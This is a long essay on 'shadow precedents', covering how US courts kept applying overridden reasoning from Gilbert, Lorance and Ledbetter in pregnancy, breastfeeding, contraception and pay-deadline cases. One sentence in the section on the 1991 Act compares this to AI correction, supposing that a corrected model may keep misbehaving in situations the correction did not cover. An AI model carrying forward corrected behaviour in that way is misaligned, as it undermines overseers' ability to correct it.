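# Shadow precedents: how courts keep applying reasoning that legislatures have overridden, and what this suggests about correcting AI systems

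## What an override changes and what it leaves standing

In *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* (1976), the United States Supreme Court held that an employer had not discriminated on the basis of sex by leaving pregnancy out of its disability insurance. Congress overrode the decision in 1978 by amending the statute so that sex discrimination includes discrimination over "pregnancy, childbirth, or related medical conditions". Some federal courts kept using the reasoning from *Gilbert* when women complained of discrimination over breastfeeding, and courts have split in a similar way over employers' health plans that leave out contraception.

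The legal scholar Deborah Widiss coined the term "shadow precedent" in *Shadow Precedents and the Separation of Powers* (2009). A precedent is an earlier decision that courts follow in later, similar cases. A shadow precedent is one whose result the legislature has rejected but which courts still treat as authority, typically in situations the legislature did not mention. Her examples come from American employment law, where Congress and the Supreme Court have often disagreed, though she expects similar principles to apply in most American states.

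### Overriding and overruling

A legislature that dislikes a court's reading of a statute can change the statute. American lawyers call the new law an override. An overruling is a court's rejection of an earlier decision made by itself or by a court below it. *Communication Breakdown* (Widiss, 2020) keeps the two terms apart because Congress cannot overrule a decision and can only supersede it by enacting new law. Congress also cannot use an ordinary statute to undo a ruling that rests on the Constitution, because the courts have the last word there.

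The difference between an override and an overruling matters even though the pregnant employee wins either way. A court that overrules a decision normally writes an opinion explaining what was wrong with the old reasoning and what should replace it. An override may be only a few lines long. It changes the outcome for whatever those lines cover, but the old opinion stays in the law reports, never officially overruled, until a court considers what the amendment did to it. A standard academic definition, proposed by William Eskridge in 1991, counts among overrides a statute that completely overrules a holding, just as a later court would. Widiss objects that this assumes, without showing, that a statute can do what a court does when it overrules a decision.

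A decision's holding is what the court decided on the question before it. Its rationale is the reasoning about the statutory words that led to the holding. Widiss's definition of rationale excludes general maxims of interpretation, which a court could use on any statute. A competently drafted override supersedes the holding, but Congress may have written nothing about the rationale.

That silence causes the most difficulty for lower courts. A federal trial judge must apply the statute as Congress has amended it, and must also follow every Supreme Court precedent that Congress has not clearly superseded. If the judge suspects that Congress meant to reject all of the old reasoning but can find no words in the amendment that do so, the easiest way to meet both obligations is to read the amendment narrowly and apply the old reasoning to everything else. Widiss adds that judges in a hierarchy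 worry far more about a higher court reversing them than about Congress overriding them.

The Supreme Court is freer because it can overrule its own decisions, and it has listed later action by Congress as a possible ground for doing so. But it is especially reluctant to overrule its readings of statutes, and its stated reason is that Congress can correct them. In *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), it kept a line of decisions whose "inconsistency or illogic" it was willing to admit, and left the remedy to Congress. An error can therefore survive because the Court leaves correction to Congress, and courts then read Congress's correction as narrowly as its words allow.

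In *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, Christiansen and Eskridge (2014) recall that scholars long believed Congress rarely used its power to override court decisions, until Eskridge's 1991 study found that overrides had multiplied after 1967. Between 1975 and 1990, each Congress overrode about a dozen of the Supreme Court's readings of statutes and roughly twice as many lower-court decisions. That is a respectable number, given that members introduce more than 10,000 bills in each Congress and fewer than a tenth of them become law.

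A court's reading of a statute also affects later cases with different facts. Much of the litigation concerns Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Once the Supreme Court has settled what a phrase in Title VII means, courts apply that reading in later Title VII cases. They also use it as a guide when they interpret related statutes, meaning those with similar wording and purpose. Congress largely copied the wording of Title VII into the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 and the employment provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, and courts usually read the three alike.

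Courts often justify this by supposing that when Congress borrows words, it also means to borrow the authoritative readings of them. That cannot explain why a plurality of the Supreme Court in 2005 applied a 1971 reading of Title VII to the 1967 age statute, since the Congress of 1967 could hardly have had that reading in mind. Courts must also want to keep the law uniform. Whatever the reason, an override can leave gaps in situations under the same statute that the new words do not name, and in related statutes that Congress did not amend.

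### Three readings of a narrow amendment

Suppose a city bans vehicles from its park. A court acquits a cyclist, reasoning that a vehicle must have an engine. The city council responds by adding a sentence to the ordinance that defines "vehicle" to include a bicycle. Later, somebody drives a horse and cart through the park, and the case comes before a judge bound by the first court's decisions.

Widiss distinguishes three things such an amendment might mean. The council may have accepted the engine test and made an exception to it for bicycles, in which case the cart is allowed. It may have rejected the engine test along with the acquittal. Then the judge should read "vehicle" in a way that would have covered the bicycle from the start, and that reading very likely covers the cart too. Or the council may have nullified the decision, so the judge disregards it and returns to the word itself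 and other courts' earlier interpretations of it.

Rejecting a decision's rationale and nullifying the decision often have the same practical effect. The effects differ when the older law contains something that can't be derived from the amendment itself, as in *CBOCS West v. Humphries* (2008). A civil rights statute from just after the Civil War gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens have. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that this statute did not cover harassment on the job. Lower courts relied on that decision to stop allowing retaliation claims under the statute, meaning claims by workers whose employers punished them for complaining of discrimination. Congress overrode the 1989 decision in 1991 but did not mention retaliation. In *CBOCS*, the Court allowed retaliation claims by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the amendment had nullified the 1989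 decision and restored the earlier law, which included a 1969 decision allowing retaliation claims under a companion statute.

None of the readings settles what happens to older decisions that the overridden one relied on. If the engine test came from an earlier case about skateboards, the council's sentence about bicycles does not override that case, and a judge who wants to use the engine test can cite the skateboard case instead.

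Widiss found in 2009 that the Supreme Court had never clearly explained which reading is correct or how a judge should choose. Courts chose case by case, and they often chose the exception. The maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which holds that naming one thing excludes others, supports that choice. By that logic, the council could have mentioned carts along with bicycles but did not, so carts must lie outside the amendment and under the old engine test. The same argument applies across statutes. Because Congress amended Title VII and left the age statute alone, the argument goes, it must have been content for the overridden reading to govern age cases.

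The maxim makes some sense for a statute that drafters write from scratch, where a list is at least evidence that they thought about what to include. But an override responds to a lawsuit, and the council added bicycles to the ordinance because a court had let a cyclist off. If the council believed all along that "vehicle" covers bicycles, its new sentence is in a way redundant, and only the court's decision made it necessary. If courts infer from that sentence that the council meant to exclude everything else, then the more exactly a legislature corrects one mistake, the more firmly it entrenches the reasoning behind it.

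There is still a respectable case for the narrow reading. Only the enacted words have passed both houses of Congress and gone to the President, and an override may be narrow because a broader one would have failed. Widiss concedes that treating the rationale as superseded risks overriding more than a majority would have voted for. She also accepts that Congress sometimes wants only an exception, and that a phrase such as "provided however" would be good evidence of this. But she objects to courts inferring an exception from silence, because Congress may not have considered related situations, or may have assumed that the override covered them.

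Knowing why Congress acted can help. *Communication Breakdown* uses Christiansen and Eskridge's distinction between restorative overrides, which denounce the court's reading as incorrect, and overrides that update or clarify the law. Congress often passes updating overrides because judges have asked for them, and often as part of a general overhaul of an area such as bankruptcy or tax law. After a restorative override, it is hard to argue that Congress accepted the old rationale and merely wanted an exception. After an updating override, the old rationale may have been a sound account of the old text, and the court has to work out how much of that text is left. But Congress often puts its denunciation in a committee report rather than in the statute, and some judges refuse on principle to consult committee reports.

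The political scientist Jeb Barnes, whose findings Widiss reports, examined a random sample of 100 overrides that Congress passed between 1974 and 1990. After 49 of them, regional appeals courts still disagreed substantially, either with one another or repeatedly within the same court. Disagreement followed all 21 of the overrides in which Congress had left the courts to develop the new standard, but also 23 of the 68 in which Congress had tried to resolve the question itself. Tax overrides almost always produced agreement, while none of the civil rights overrides in the sample did.

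Judges can disagree about new wording without relying on the old decision, so these figures indicate how much room there is for shadow precedents, not how many exist. Widiss also acknowledges that employment discrimination may be an unusual field. It divides judges along party lines and overlaps with constitutional questions on which courts guard their authority. She also picked her examples because courts had disagreed about them.

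### Two senses of "shadow precedent"

The term has broadened since she coined it. In the 2009 article, it refers to overridden reasoning that courts apply to questions the override doesn't address. *After the Override* (Widiss and Broughman, 2017), which compares how often courts cite overridden and overruled decisions, uses it for any ongoing citation of overridden precedents.

The wider sense covers different kinds of conduct. One judge may study the amendment and conclude, perhaps reasonably, that it does not reach the case at hand. Another may not know the amendment exists. A third may rightly cite the old decision for a part that Congress never touched. For example, Congress overrode what the Supreme Court decided in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) about employers who act from mixed motives, but the decision also established that acting on sexual stereotypes can be unlawful discrimination,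 and that part is still good law. A count of citations therefore cannot show by itself how many courts went wrong, as *Communication Breakdown* acknowledges. Close reading of a few lines of cases can show how courts reason their way back to a rejected decision, but not how common this is across the law as a whole.

### The Civil Rights Act of 1991

Many of the disputed overrides come from one statute, the Civil Rights Act of 1991. In 1989 the Supreme Court had sharply cut back employees' rights under the discrimination laws in a series of decisions. Congress passed a bill to undo those decisions in 1990, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, and Congress narrowly failed to enact it over his veto. Bush signed the 1991 Act, which responded to twelve Supreme Court decisions on employment discrimination and related questions of lawyers' fees.

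The 1991 Act became law through compromise, and two of the changes bear on how courts have read it since. First, the 1990 bill would have applied retroactively, generally from the day before each decision, as though the Court's readings had never had legal effect. The 1991 Act has no such provision. Second, the drafters rewrote the statement of purpose. The stated purpose of the 1990 bill, and of the version the House first passed in 1991, was to respond to the Court's decisions "by restoring the civil rights protections" that they had cut back. In the final text, which follows a Republican counterproposal, the purpose is to respond "by expanding the scope of relevant civil rights statutes".

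If Congress had said it was restoring protections, it would have been telling the courts that they had misread the old law, which would have favoured treating the twelve rationales as rejected. By saying instead that it was expanding them, Congress seems to accept the courts' reading and to want more generous protections from then on, which makes it easier to treat each override as an exception. In 1994 the Supreme Court relied partly on the change of wording when it refused to apply the Act to earlier conduct, and in 2007 a majority quoted "expanding" while confining one of the overrides to the specific situation Congress had named. A year later, in *CBOCS*, the Court did not discuss the word and restored the earlier law anyway.

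Legislators who settled for "expanding" in a negotiation probably did not mean to endorse the reasoning of the decisions they were overriding. In their memorandum on the 1991 Act, the Senate sponsors complained that lower courts had begun to extend the rationale of one of those decisions to new situations, and they asked courts to read the Act as disapproval of the practice.

Overrides normally apply only to conduct after Congress enacts them, so for some years a court may properly apply an overridden decision to older facts. How courts treat the decision after that is relevant to people who correct AI systems, because a model that has stopped misbehaving in the situations its developers corrected may still misbehave in similar situations that the correction didn't cover.

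## Pregnancy discrimination: Gilbert after the 1978 amendment

*General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* is the clearest example of overridden reasoning that survived within the same statute, because some lower courts kept using its rationale even after the Supreme Court confirmed in 1983 that Congress had rejected both the rationale and the result. Courts that follow overridden reasoning can usually cite doubt about whether Congress rejected the rationale too.

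### The reasoning and its constitutional source

General Electric paid 60 per cent of normal weekly earnings, for up to 26 weeks, to employees who were too ill or injured to work. It paid nothing for absences due to pregnancy. One employee, Emma Furch, went on pregnancy leave in April 1972, gave birth to a stillborn child, and later that month was in hospital with a blood clot in her lung. The clot had nothing to do with the pregnancy, but the company refused that claim too, because under its rules her pregnancy leave had ended her cover. Seven women and their union sued under Title VII and won at trial and on appeal.

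The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* (1976). Title VII bans discrimination because of sex but doesn't define discrimination, so Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, turned to constitutional law for its meaning. Two years earlier, in *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the Court had upheld a California state insurance scheme that similarly excluded pregnancy. As Ross recounts in *Geduldig v. Aiello (1974)*, Carolyn Aiello and three other women had challenged the scheme under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Rehnquist considered the Court's decision in that case "precisely in point".

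Rehnquist took most of that answer from a footnote in *Geduldig*, which said that California's scheme divided people into "pregnant women and nonpregnant persons". The first group is all women, but the second includes both sexes, so the Court reasoned that the scheme classified people by a physical condition and not by sex. Rehnquist applied this to General Electric's plan. He then considered whether the plan, though neutral on its face, was worth less to women in practice, and found no proof that it was. The company already spent more on women ($82.57 per insured woman in 1970, against $45.76 per man), and the plan covered the same risks for everyone. Quoting *Geduldig*, he wrote that there was "no risk from which men are protected and women are not". He added that an employer can lawfully offer no disability plan at all, even though women would lose more than men because of pregnancy, and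 he saw no more discrimination in a plan that left some risks out.

Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, disputed the claim about risks. The plan covered prostate operations, vasectomies and circumcisions, which only men undergo, as well as sports injuries, attempted suicide and injuries suffered while committing a crime. Pregnancy was the only disability it left out. Brennan wrote that, on the majority's reasoning, a company could exclude every ailment that mainly afflicts women and still call its plan equal, because it would cover both women and men for prostate operations.

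Justice John Paul Stevens objected to how the majority had divided people. He wrote that insurance deals with future risks, so the relevant division is "between persons who face a risk of pregnancy and those who do not", and everyone who faces that risk is a woman. He also thought *Geduldig* was irrelevant, because Congress could not have relied in 1964 on an opinion the Court wrote in 1974. All six federal appeals courts that had considered the question had ruled for the employees.

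### What Congress wrote in 1978

The Pregnancy Discrimination Act added a definition to Title VII. Under that definition, the terms "because of sex" and "on the basis of sex" include, but are not limited to, "pregnancy, childbirth, or related medical conditions". A second clause requires employers to treat women affected by these conditions the same as other workers "similar in their ability or inability to work".

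Much of the later disagreement is about the word "include". If pregnancy is an example of what "because of sex" had always meant, a court has to explain why it counts as sex discrimination. Under the explanation in the *Gilbert* dissents, an employer discriminates by sex when it singles out for worse treatment a condition that only women have, which plainly covers breastfeeding too. If Congress instead added pregnancy to the phrase as a new item, any female condition it did not list remains outside the ban, as it was under *Gilbert*.

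The legislators who promoted the Act left little doubt about which they intended. The House committee reported that the dissenting Justices had "correctly interpreted" Title VII. Representative Augustus Hawkins told the House that the bill did not really add anything to Title VII as he and most of his colleagues had understood it, and Senator Jacob Javits called it "corrective legislation". Congress did not include any of these statements in the text it enacted.

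### The Supreme Court's answer in 1983

The first related case to reach the Supreme Court concerned male employees. A shipbuilding company had changed its health plan to comply with the new Act, giving female employees the same hospital cover for pregnancy as for other conditions. It kept the old limits for the wives of male employees, including a $500 ceiling on most hospital charges for an uncomplicated birth. Congress had mainly debated the treatment of working women, and the Act's second clause refers only to them, so the husbands had a weak claim if the Act was only an exception to *Gilbert*.

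They won by seven votes to two. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Newport News Shipbuilding & Dry Dock Co. v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1983) that Congress had "unambiguously expressed its disapproval of both the holding and the reasoning" in *Gilbert*. Stevens, now writing for the majority, refused to draw a "negative inference" from Congress's focus on female employees. He reasoned that an employer who treats pregnancy worse than other conditions discriminates by sex, and that an employee's spouse is always of the opposite sex. A plan that gives wives less than it gives husbands therefore gives male employees less than female ones.

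Rehnquist, who had written *Gilbert*, dissented, joined by Justice Lewis Powell. He accepted that Congress disliked the result in *Gilbert*, but he wrote that the Act "plainly speaks only of female employees affected by pregnancy", and that the Court, not Congress, was therefore now overruling his opinion. This is the exception reading, one of the three readings of an override described in the previous section.

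After *Newport News*, a lower court that wanted to keep using *Gilbert* for other conditions had one argument left, that the Court had rejected its reasoning only for pregnancy. The wives in *Newport News* were pregnant, which was the condition Congress had named, and Stevens at one point described the rejected reasoning as the view that excluding pregnancy is neutral because only women can become pregnant. The argument is not very strong, because Stevens also wrote that Congress had rejected the "test of discrimination" used in *Gilbert*, and courts apply a test to more than one set of facts.

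### Contraception

Bartell, a drugstore company in Washington State, had an employee prescription plan that covered nearly everything, including preventive drugs such as medicines to lower blood pressure and cholesterol, prenatal vitamins, and drugs to prevent blood clots, but not prescription contraceptives. When Jennifer Erickson sued, no federal court had yet decided whether such an exclusion was sex discrimination. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled for her in *Erickson v. Bartell Drug Co.* (2001).

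In *Erickson v. Bartell Drug Company*, Judge Robert Lasnik conceded that Congress had no specific intention about contraceptives in 1978. He thought this did not matter, because in passing the Act Congress had embraced the broader understanding of Title VII in the *Gilbert* dissents. Widiss singles out the opinion for its clarity on this point. Lasnik held that "mere facial parity of coverage" did not excuse an employer for excluding a benefit designed only for women. He thereby rejected Rehnquist's reasoning that a plan treats men and women equally if it covers the same risks for both. The case later ended in a class settlement (Koslof 2008).

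The Eighth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *In re Union Pacific Railroad Employment Practices Litigation* (2007). The railroad's health plans excluded all contraception for both sexes, from pills and condoms to vasectomies, unless an employee needed it for some other medical reason. Judge Raymond Gruender first held that contraception is not "related" to pregnancy within the meaning of the 1978 Act, because people use it before any pregnancy begins. The court had said the same of infertility treatment in 1996.

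He then asked whether, apart from the Act, the exclusion was ordinary sex discrimination. The trial court had compared coverage of contraceptives with coverage of other preventive medicine and found that women did worse. Gruender held that the proper comparison was with "the medical benefit in question, contraception". The plans covered contraception for neither sex, so he concluded that they treated men and women alike.

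Widiss counts this among the decisions that follow *Gilbert*'s repudiated reasoning. That needs some qualification, because Gruender never relied on *Gilbert* as authority. He mentioned it as the decision Congress had responded to, and he noted that the Court had acknowledged in *Newport News* that it had been overturned, but he left out what the Court said there about *Gilbert*'s reasoning. His reasoning resembles *Gilbert*'s in its choice of comparison. If a court had judged General Electric's plan by "the medical benefit in question", it would have found that the plan gave pregnancy benefits to neither women nor men, and the company would have won again.

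Judge Kermit Bye similarly wrote in dissent that Congress had adopted the reasoning of the *Gilbert* dissenters, who understood that an equal plan may have to give women a benefit that men do not receive. Union Pacific paid for drugs to prevent prostate enlargement but not for drugs to prevent pregnancy, and only women bear the medical consequences of going without contraception.

But the railroad's plans also differed from General Electric's in a way that supports Gruender's conclusion. Brennan had complained that General Electric covered vasectomies while excluding pregnancy. Union Pacific covered neither vasectomies nor the pill, and men use contraception but do not become pregnant. A judge who fully accepted the *Gilbert* dissents could still decide for the railroad if he regarded contraception as one benefit that both sexes use. It is doubtful, though, whether a condom from a petrol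 station and a prescription drug made only for women are the same benefit. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Eighth Circuit Holds That Benefits Plans Excluding All Contraceptives Do Not Discriminate* (2008), describes the general problem as whether identical treatment is necessarily nondiscriminatory when men and women have different health care needs.

The Eighth Circuit also echoed *Gilbert* in how it treated the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII. In December 2000 the Commission had concluded that employers who cover other preventive care must also cover prescription contraceptives. Gruender gave this conclusion little weight, partly because it came 22 years after the 1978 amendment. In 1976 Rehnquist had discounted the Commission's guideline on pregnancy partly because it came eight years after Title VII was enacted. Regulations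 under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 have since required most employers' health plans to cover prescription contraceptives, so the disagreement between Lasnik and Gruender now matters much less in practice, though it remains unresolved.

### Breastfeeding

Courts in the breastfeeding cases relied openly on *Gilbert*. In *Wallace v. Pyro Mining* (1990), a federal judge in Kentucky saw "no significant difference between the situation in *Gilbert* and the case here" and wrote that any claim the plaintiff had must come from "some change in the law after *Gilbert*". He found no mention of breastfeeding in the text of the 1978 Act and ruled against her. He treated *Gilbert* as still the law of sex discrimination and the Act as a list of exceptions to it. The appeals court affirmed his ruling without approving or disapproving what he had said about *Gilbert*.

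*Martinez v. NBC* (1999), from a federal trial court in New York, is blunter. The judge wrote that Title VII does not cover distinctions among people of one sex "on the basis of criteria that are immaterial to the other", and added that *Gilbert* had made this clear more than twenty years before. He was applying Rehnquist's division between pregnant women and nonpregnant persons to breastfeeding. On this view, an employer who treats breastfeeding women worse than other women is distinguishing only among women. Widiss quotes both opinions as her plainest examples of a shadow precedent, and they are hard to read any other way. The Supreme Court had said in 1983, sixteen years before *Martinez*, that Congress had rejected *Gilbert*'s test.

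The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in *EEOC v. Houston Funding* (2013). Donnicia Venters said her employer, a debt collection firm, dismissed her after she asked to use a breast pump at work. The trial judge threw out the case, reasoning that lactation is not a condition related to pregnancy. The appeals court revived it. It held that dismissing a woman because she is lactating is sex discrimination under the general words of Title VII, because it places a burden on her that no man could suffer. It also held that lactation is a medical condition related to pregnancy, so the words Congress added in 1978 cover it.

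The first of these reasons directly contradicts *Martinez* because it treats a condition found only in women as a marker of sex. The second does not require a court to reconsider *Gilbert*. A court that counts lactation among the "related medical conditions" can rule for the employee without deciding whether *Gilbert*'s reasoning still applies to conditions outside the statute's list. Courts can therefore agree about breastfeeding and still disagree about the next condition that Congress did not name.

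### What can be said for the courts that kept it

The list of conditions in the 1978 Act offers a reasonable argument for reading it narrowly. If Congress had wanted "because of sex" to cover every condition peculiar to women, it could have said so, without mentioning childbirth or related conditions. Gruender read the phrase "but are not limited to" as a reminder that Title VII still bans sex discrimination unrelated to pregnancy. That reading is at least possible, so the phrase does not settle the matter, but the reading leaves open what such discrimination includes.

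*Newport News* itself gives the narrow reading some support. Stevens said in a footnote that the Court relied on the 1978 Act only to the extent that the Act had rejected *Gilbert*, and that the decision ultimately rested on general principles of Title VII. One of those principles is a 1978 test of whether the employer would have treated the person differently but for that person's sex. The test is hard to apply where no man can be in the same position, as with breastfeeding, because a judge acting in good faith may not know how the company would have treated a man.

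Many of these disputes also concern accommodation. Open Casebook's *Pregnancy Discrimination* calls the 1978 Act "an equal treatment mandate". In his *Union Pacific* dissent, Bye quoted his court's remark that the Act lets employers treat pregnant women as badly as they treat similarly affected employees who are not pregnant. A woman who asks for paid breaks and a private room wants something her colleagues do not get. Her complaint differs from that of Venters, who said she had lost her job for asking.

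Judges are also wary of legislators' later accounts of what an earlier Congress meant. Several senators and representatives told the Eighth Circuit that the 1978 Act covered contraception. Judge Gruender replied that he could not assume they spoke for the 1978 majorities, whose committee reports never mentioned contraception. He added that Congress could amend the statute if it had not enacted what it intended.

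All this may justify a decision against a particular employee, but it does not justify citing *Gilbert* as the reason. The judge in *Martinez* could have interpreted the text of Title VII afresh, found no man to compare the plaintiff with, and ruled for NBC. That opinion could have been challenged on its merits. But as a trial judge bound by *Newport News*, he could not properly treat the question as one the Supreme Court had settled in 1976.

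### Young v. UPS and the statutes of 2022

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Young v. United Parcel Service* (2015). Peggy Young, a driver, could not lift heavy parcels while pregnant. UPS gave lighter work to drivers injured on the job and to some others, but not to her. The company argued that the second clause of the 1978 Act only clarified the first, which added pregnancy to the list of grounds on which employers may not discriminate. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, answered that adding pregnancy to the list would not fully overturn *Gilbert*, because it would leave in place the conclusion that an employer may treat pregnancy less favourably than other conditions that make people equally unable to work.

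So the Court again refused to read the Act as merely adding pregnancy to a list. But it also rejected Young's argument that an employer must give pregnant workers the best terms it gives anybody, though an employer may have to explain why it helps many other workers and not them. Like *Newport News*, the case was about pregnancy itself, and it left the law on unlisted conditions largely unchanged.

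Congress has meanwhile dealt with some of those conditions one at a time, most importantly in two statutes of December 2022. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for limitations connected with pregnancy, childbirth or related medical conditions, unless this would cause undue hardship. The PUMP for Nursing Mothers Act extends to many more workers a right, first enacted in 2010, to break time and a private place to express milk for a year after a birth. A plaintiff like the one in *Martinez* would now have other laws to rely on. But neither statute changes the definition of "because of sex" in Title VII, and the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act repeats the phrase "related medical conditions" from the 1978 Act. Courts that disagreed about what the phrase covers in the older Act can disagree about it in the newer one too.

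### Geduldig was never open to override

The 1978 amendment did not override *Geduldig*, because an ordinary statute cannot override a decision that interprets the Constitution. *Geduldig* is therefore not a shadow precedent, and a court that follows it in an equal protection case is following the law. *The Constitutionality of Pregnancy Discrimination*, an article about the decision's lingering effects, accordingly looks for ways to force its reversal.

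The Court has relied on *Geduldig* in two recent cases. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, the majority cited it to support the view that regulating a medical procedure only one sex can undergo does not call for stricter constitutional review, unless the regulation is a pretext for discrimination. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Court upheld a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers and hormones to treat gender dysphoria. Chief Justice John Roberts used *Geduldig*'s division into two groups. He reasoned that only transgender people might seek the drugs for the prohibited purposes, but both transgender people and others might seek them for the permitted ones, so the law did not classify by transgender status.

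These are constitutional rulings, and they do not change the 1978 Act. But in *Gilbert*, Rehnquist took an argument from constitutional law and applied it to Title VII, and a later court can do the same without mentioning *Gilbert*. In *Lange v. Houston County* (2025), the full Eleventh Circuit held that a Georgia county had not violated Title VII by excluding sex-change surgery from its employees' health plan. The plan did not cover the surgery for anyone, male or female, and the majority relied on *Skrmetti*.

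Whether this revives what Congress rejected in 1978 depends on how much Congress rejected. If the Court in *Newport News* rejected the whole idea that a health plan is neutral so long as it denies the same treatment to both sexes, then a Title VII court should hesitate to bring that idea back by relying on a constitutional case. The county can fairly reply that the 1978 Act concerns pregnancy, that both men and women may seek the surgery, and that the *Gilbert* dissenters objected to excluding something that happens only to women.

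## Time limits for pay claims: from Lorance to Ledbetter

The lower courts that kept using *Gilbert* contradicted what the Supreme Court had said in 1983. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (2007), the Supreme Court itself relied on a decision that Congress had overridden in 1991. Congress then overrode *Ledbetter* too, and appeals courts have read that override narrowly.

### When the clock starts

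Before suing under Title VII, a worker must file a charge, which is a formal complaint, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. She has 180 days "after the alleged unlawful employment practice occurred", or up to 300 days where a state or local agency also handles such complaints. The date of the practice is usually clear when an employer dismisses somebody, but much less clear when an employer makes one biased decision and the worker feels the effects for years.

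In *United Air Lines v. Evans* (1977), an airline had forced a flight attendant to resign because she married. It later rehired her but gave her no seniority credit for her earlier service. She had missed the deadline for challenging the dismissal, so she argued that the seniority system continued the old discrimination. The Supreme Court held that the dismissal no longer had legal consequences. In *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), a college denied a teacher tenure and gave him a final one-year contract. The Court counted the filing period from when the college told him of the tenure decision, even though he lost his job a year later.

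The Court reached the opposite result on pay in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), where a public employer was still paying Black workers less under a pay structure that predated Title VII. It held that each week's paycheck was a new violation if it gave a Black worker less than a white worker in a similar position. One way to reconcile the three decisions is to treat pay differently, because the employer repeats the wrong every payday. Another is to limit *Bazemore* to employers who discriminate openly.

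### Lorance and the amendment of 1991

The Court chose the second explanation in *Lorance v. AT&T Technologies, Inc.* (1989). Men had traditionally held the better-paid tester jobs at an AT&T electronics plant. Until 1979, a worker promoted to tester kept all the seniority she had earned in the plant. In July of that year, when more women were qualifying for these jobs, the company and the union agreed to count only time spent as a tester, though a tester could regain her full seniority after five years and a training programme. Patricia Lorance and two other women became testers between 1978 and 1980, and AT&T demoted them during a downturn in 1982. Under the old rule they would have kept their tester jobs. They filed charges in April 1983, alleging that the company and the union had changed the rule to protect the men.

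The Court held, five to three, that the women had filed too late. Title VII gives seniority systems special protection, and a worker can challenge one only by proving that somebody intended to discriminate. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the only intentional discrimination the women alleged was the signing of the 1979 agreement. In his view, the system treated men and women alike from then on, and the demotions were delayed effects like those in *Evans* and *Ricks*. He acknowledged that one could regard each demotion as a new violation, but wrote that earlier cases had rejected that theory. He also worried that a tester could otherwise challenge the system "in 1983, 1993, 2003, or beyond" and upset the expectations of other employees who had planned around its rules.

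Scalia dealt with *Bazemore* in a footnote. He wrote that an employer discriminates every time it applies a system that openly gives men twice the seniority that women get for the same service, but discriminates only once, on adopting the system, if it looks neutral and only its purpose is discriminatory.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought this distinction rewarded employers clever enough to disguise their discrimination. Women in Lorance's position now had to "sue anticipatorily or forever hold their peace". Two of the three plaintiffs had not been testers when the rule changed, and none of them could have known that she would lose the job because of a recession. Widiss adds that *Bazemore* does not fit Scalia's footnote well, because the pay structure in that case was no longer openly discriminatory by the time the workers sued.

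Justice John Paul Stevens had dissented in *Ricks* and still thought it wrong. But he joined the *Lorance* majority, reasoning that the Court's reading of a statute, rather than an individual Justice's view, becomes part of the law.

Congress overrode *Lorance* in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The amendment applies "with respect to a seniority system" that an employer has adopted for a discriminatory purpose. An unlawful practice occurs when the employer adopts the system, again when a worker becomes subject to it, and again when its application injures her. It makes no difference whether the purpose is apparent on the face of the system. Congress therefore rejected the distinction that Scalia had used to set *Bazemore* aside, but it did so in a provision about seniority systems.

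The Senate sponsors complained in their 1991 memorandum that *Lorance* was spreading. Lower courts had already applied it to promotion policies and to age discrimination. The House bill would have addressed this with a general rule that started the clock when any practice was "applied to affect adversely" the worker, if that came later. Congress left the general rule out. Widiss argues that this does not show approval of *Lorance* elsewhere, because legislators could have opposed the rule on the ground that it might greatly widen liability for many other acts. But a judge looking for a reason to read the amendment narrowly could point out that Congress had considered a broad version and enacted a narrow one.

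Lower courts went on citing *Lorance* after 1991, sometimes without mentioning the amendment. In *Lettis v. U.S. Postal Service* (1998), a federal trial court in New York quoted it to support the rule that the time limit runs from the discriminatory act, not from its most painful consequences. Those words come from *Ricks*, which *Lorance* was quoting, so the court could have reached the same conclusion by citing *Ricks* instead of an overridden decision.

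### How the majority used Lorance in 2007

Lilly Ledbetter worked for Goodyear in Alabama from 1979 to 1998. By the end she was the only woman among the plant's area managers. Goodyear paid her $3,727 a month and paid the fifteen male area managers between $4,286 and $5,236, according to Fox (2015), in *An Interpretation and Application of the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act*. She learned of the gap from an anonymous note. The company based raises on performance evaluations, and at trial Ledbetter presented evidence that supervisors had marked her down because she was a woman. The jury found for her, but the Eleventh Circuit set the verdict aside because the last biased evaluation had come several years before she filed her charge.

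The Supreme Court agreed with the Eleventh Circuit by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito began with *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), in which the Court had said that dismissals, refusals to hire and failures to promote are discrete acts, each with its own deadline. He treated pay decisions the same way, and used *Evans*, *Ricks* and *Lorance* to show that later effects of such an act do not start a new filing period. In a passage quoted by the ABA Journal, he reasoned that an employer who issues a paycheck without bias does not break the law merely because "it gives some effect to an intentional discriminatory act" from before the filing period.

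*Bazemore* was the obvious difficulty, because Ledbetter's paychecks were smaller than those of men in similar positions. Alito answered with the distinction drawn in *Lorance*. The employer in *Bazemore* had a facially discriminatory pay structure, he reasoned, and Goodyear did not. He dealt with the override in a footnote, writing that Congress had amended Title VII "to cover the specific situation involved in that case" and that the amendment concerned only seniority systems. He also relied on the word "expanding" in the 1991 Act's statement of purpose.

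Congress had never overridden *Evans*, *Ricks* or *Morgan*, so they were still good law, like the skateboard case in the park example. The majority could have relied on them alone for the idea that the later effects of past discrimination do not restart the time limit. It would have had more trouble explaining *Bazemore* without *Lorance*, because its explanation relied on the distinction between open and disguised discrimination, the part of *Lorance* that Congress had most plainly rejected.

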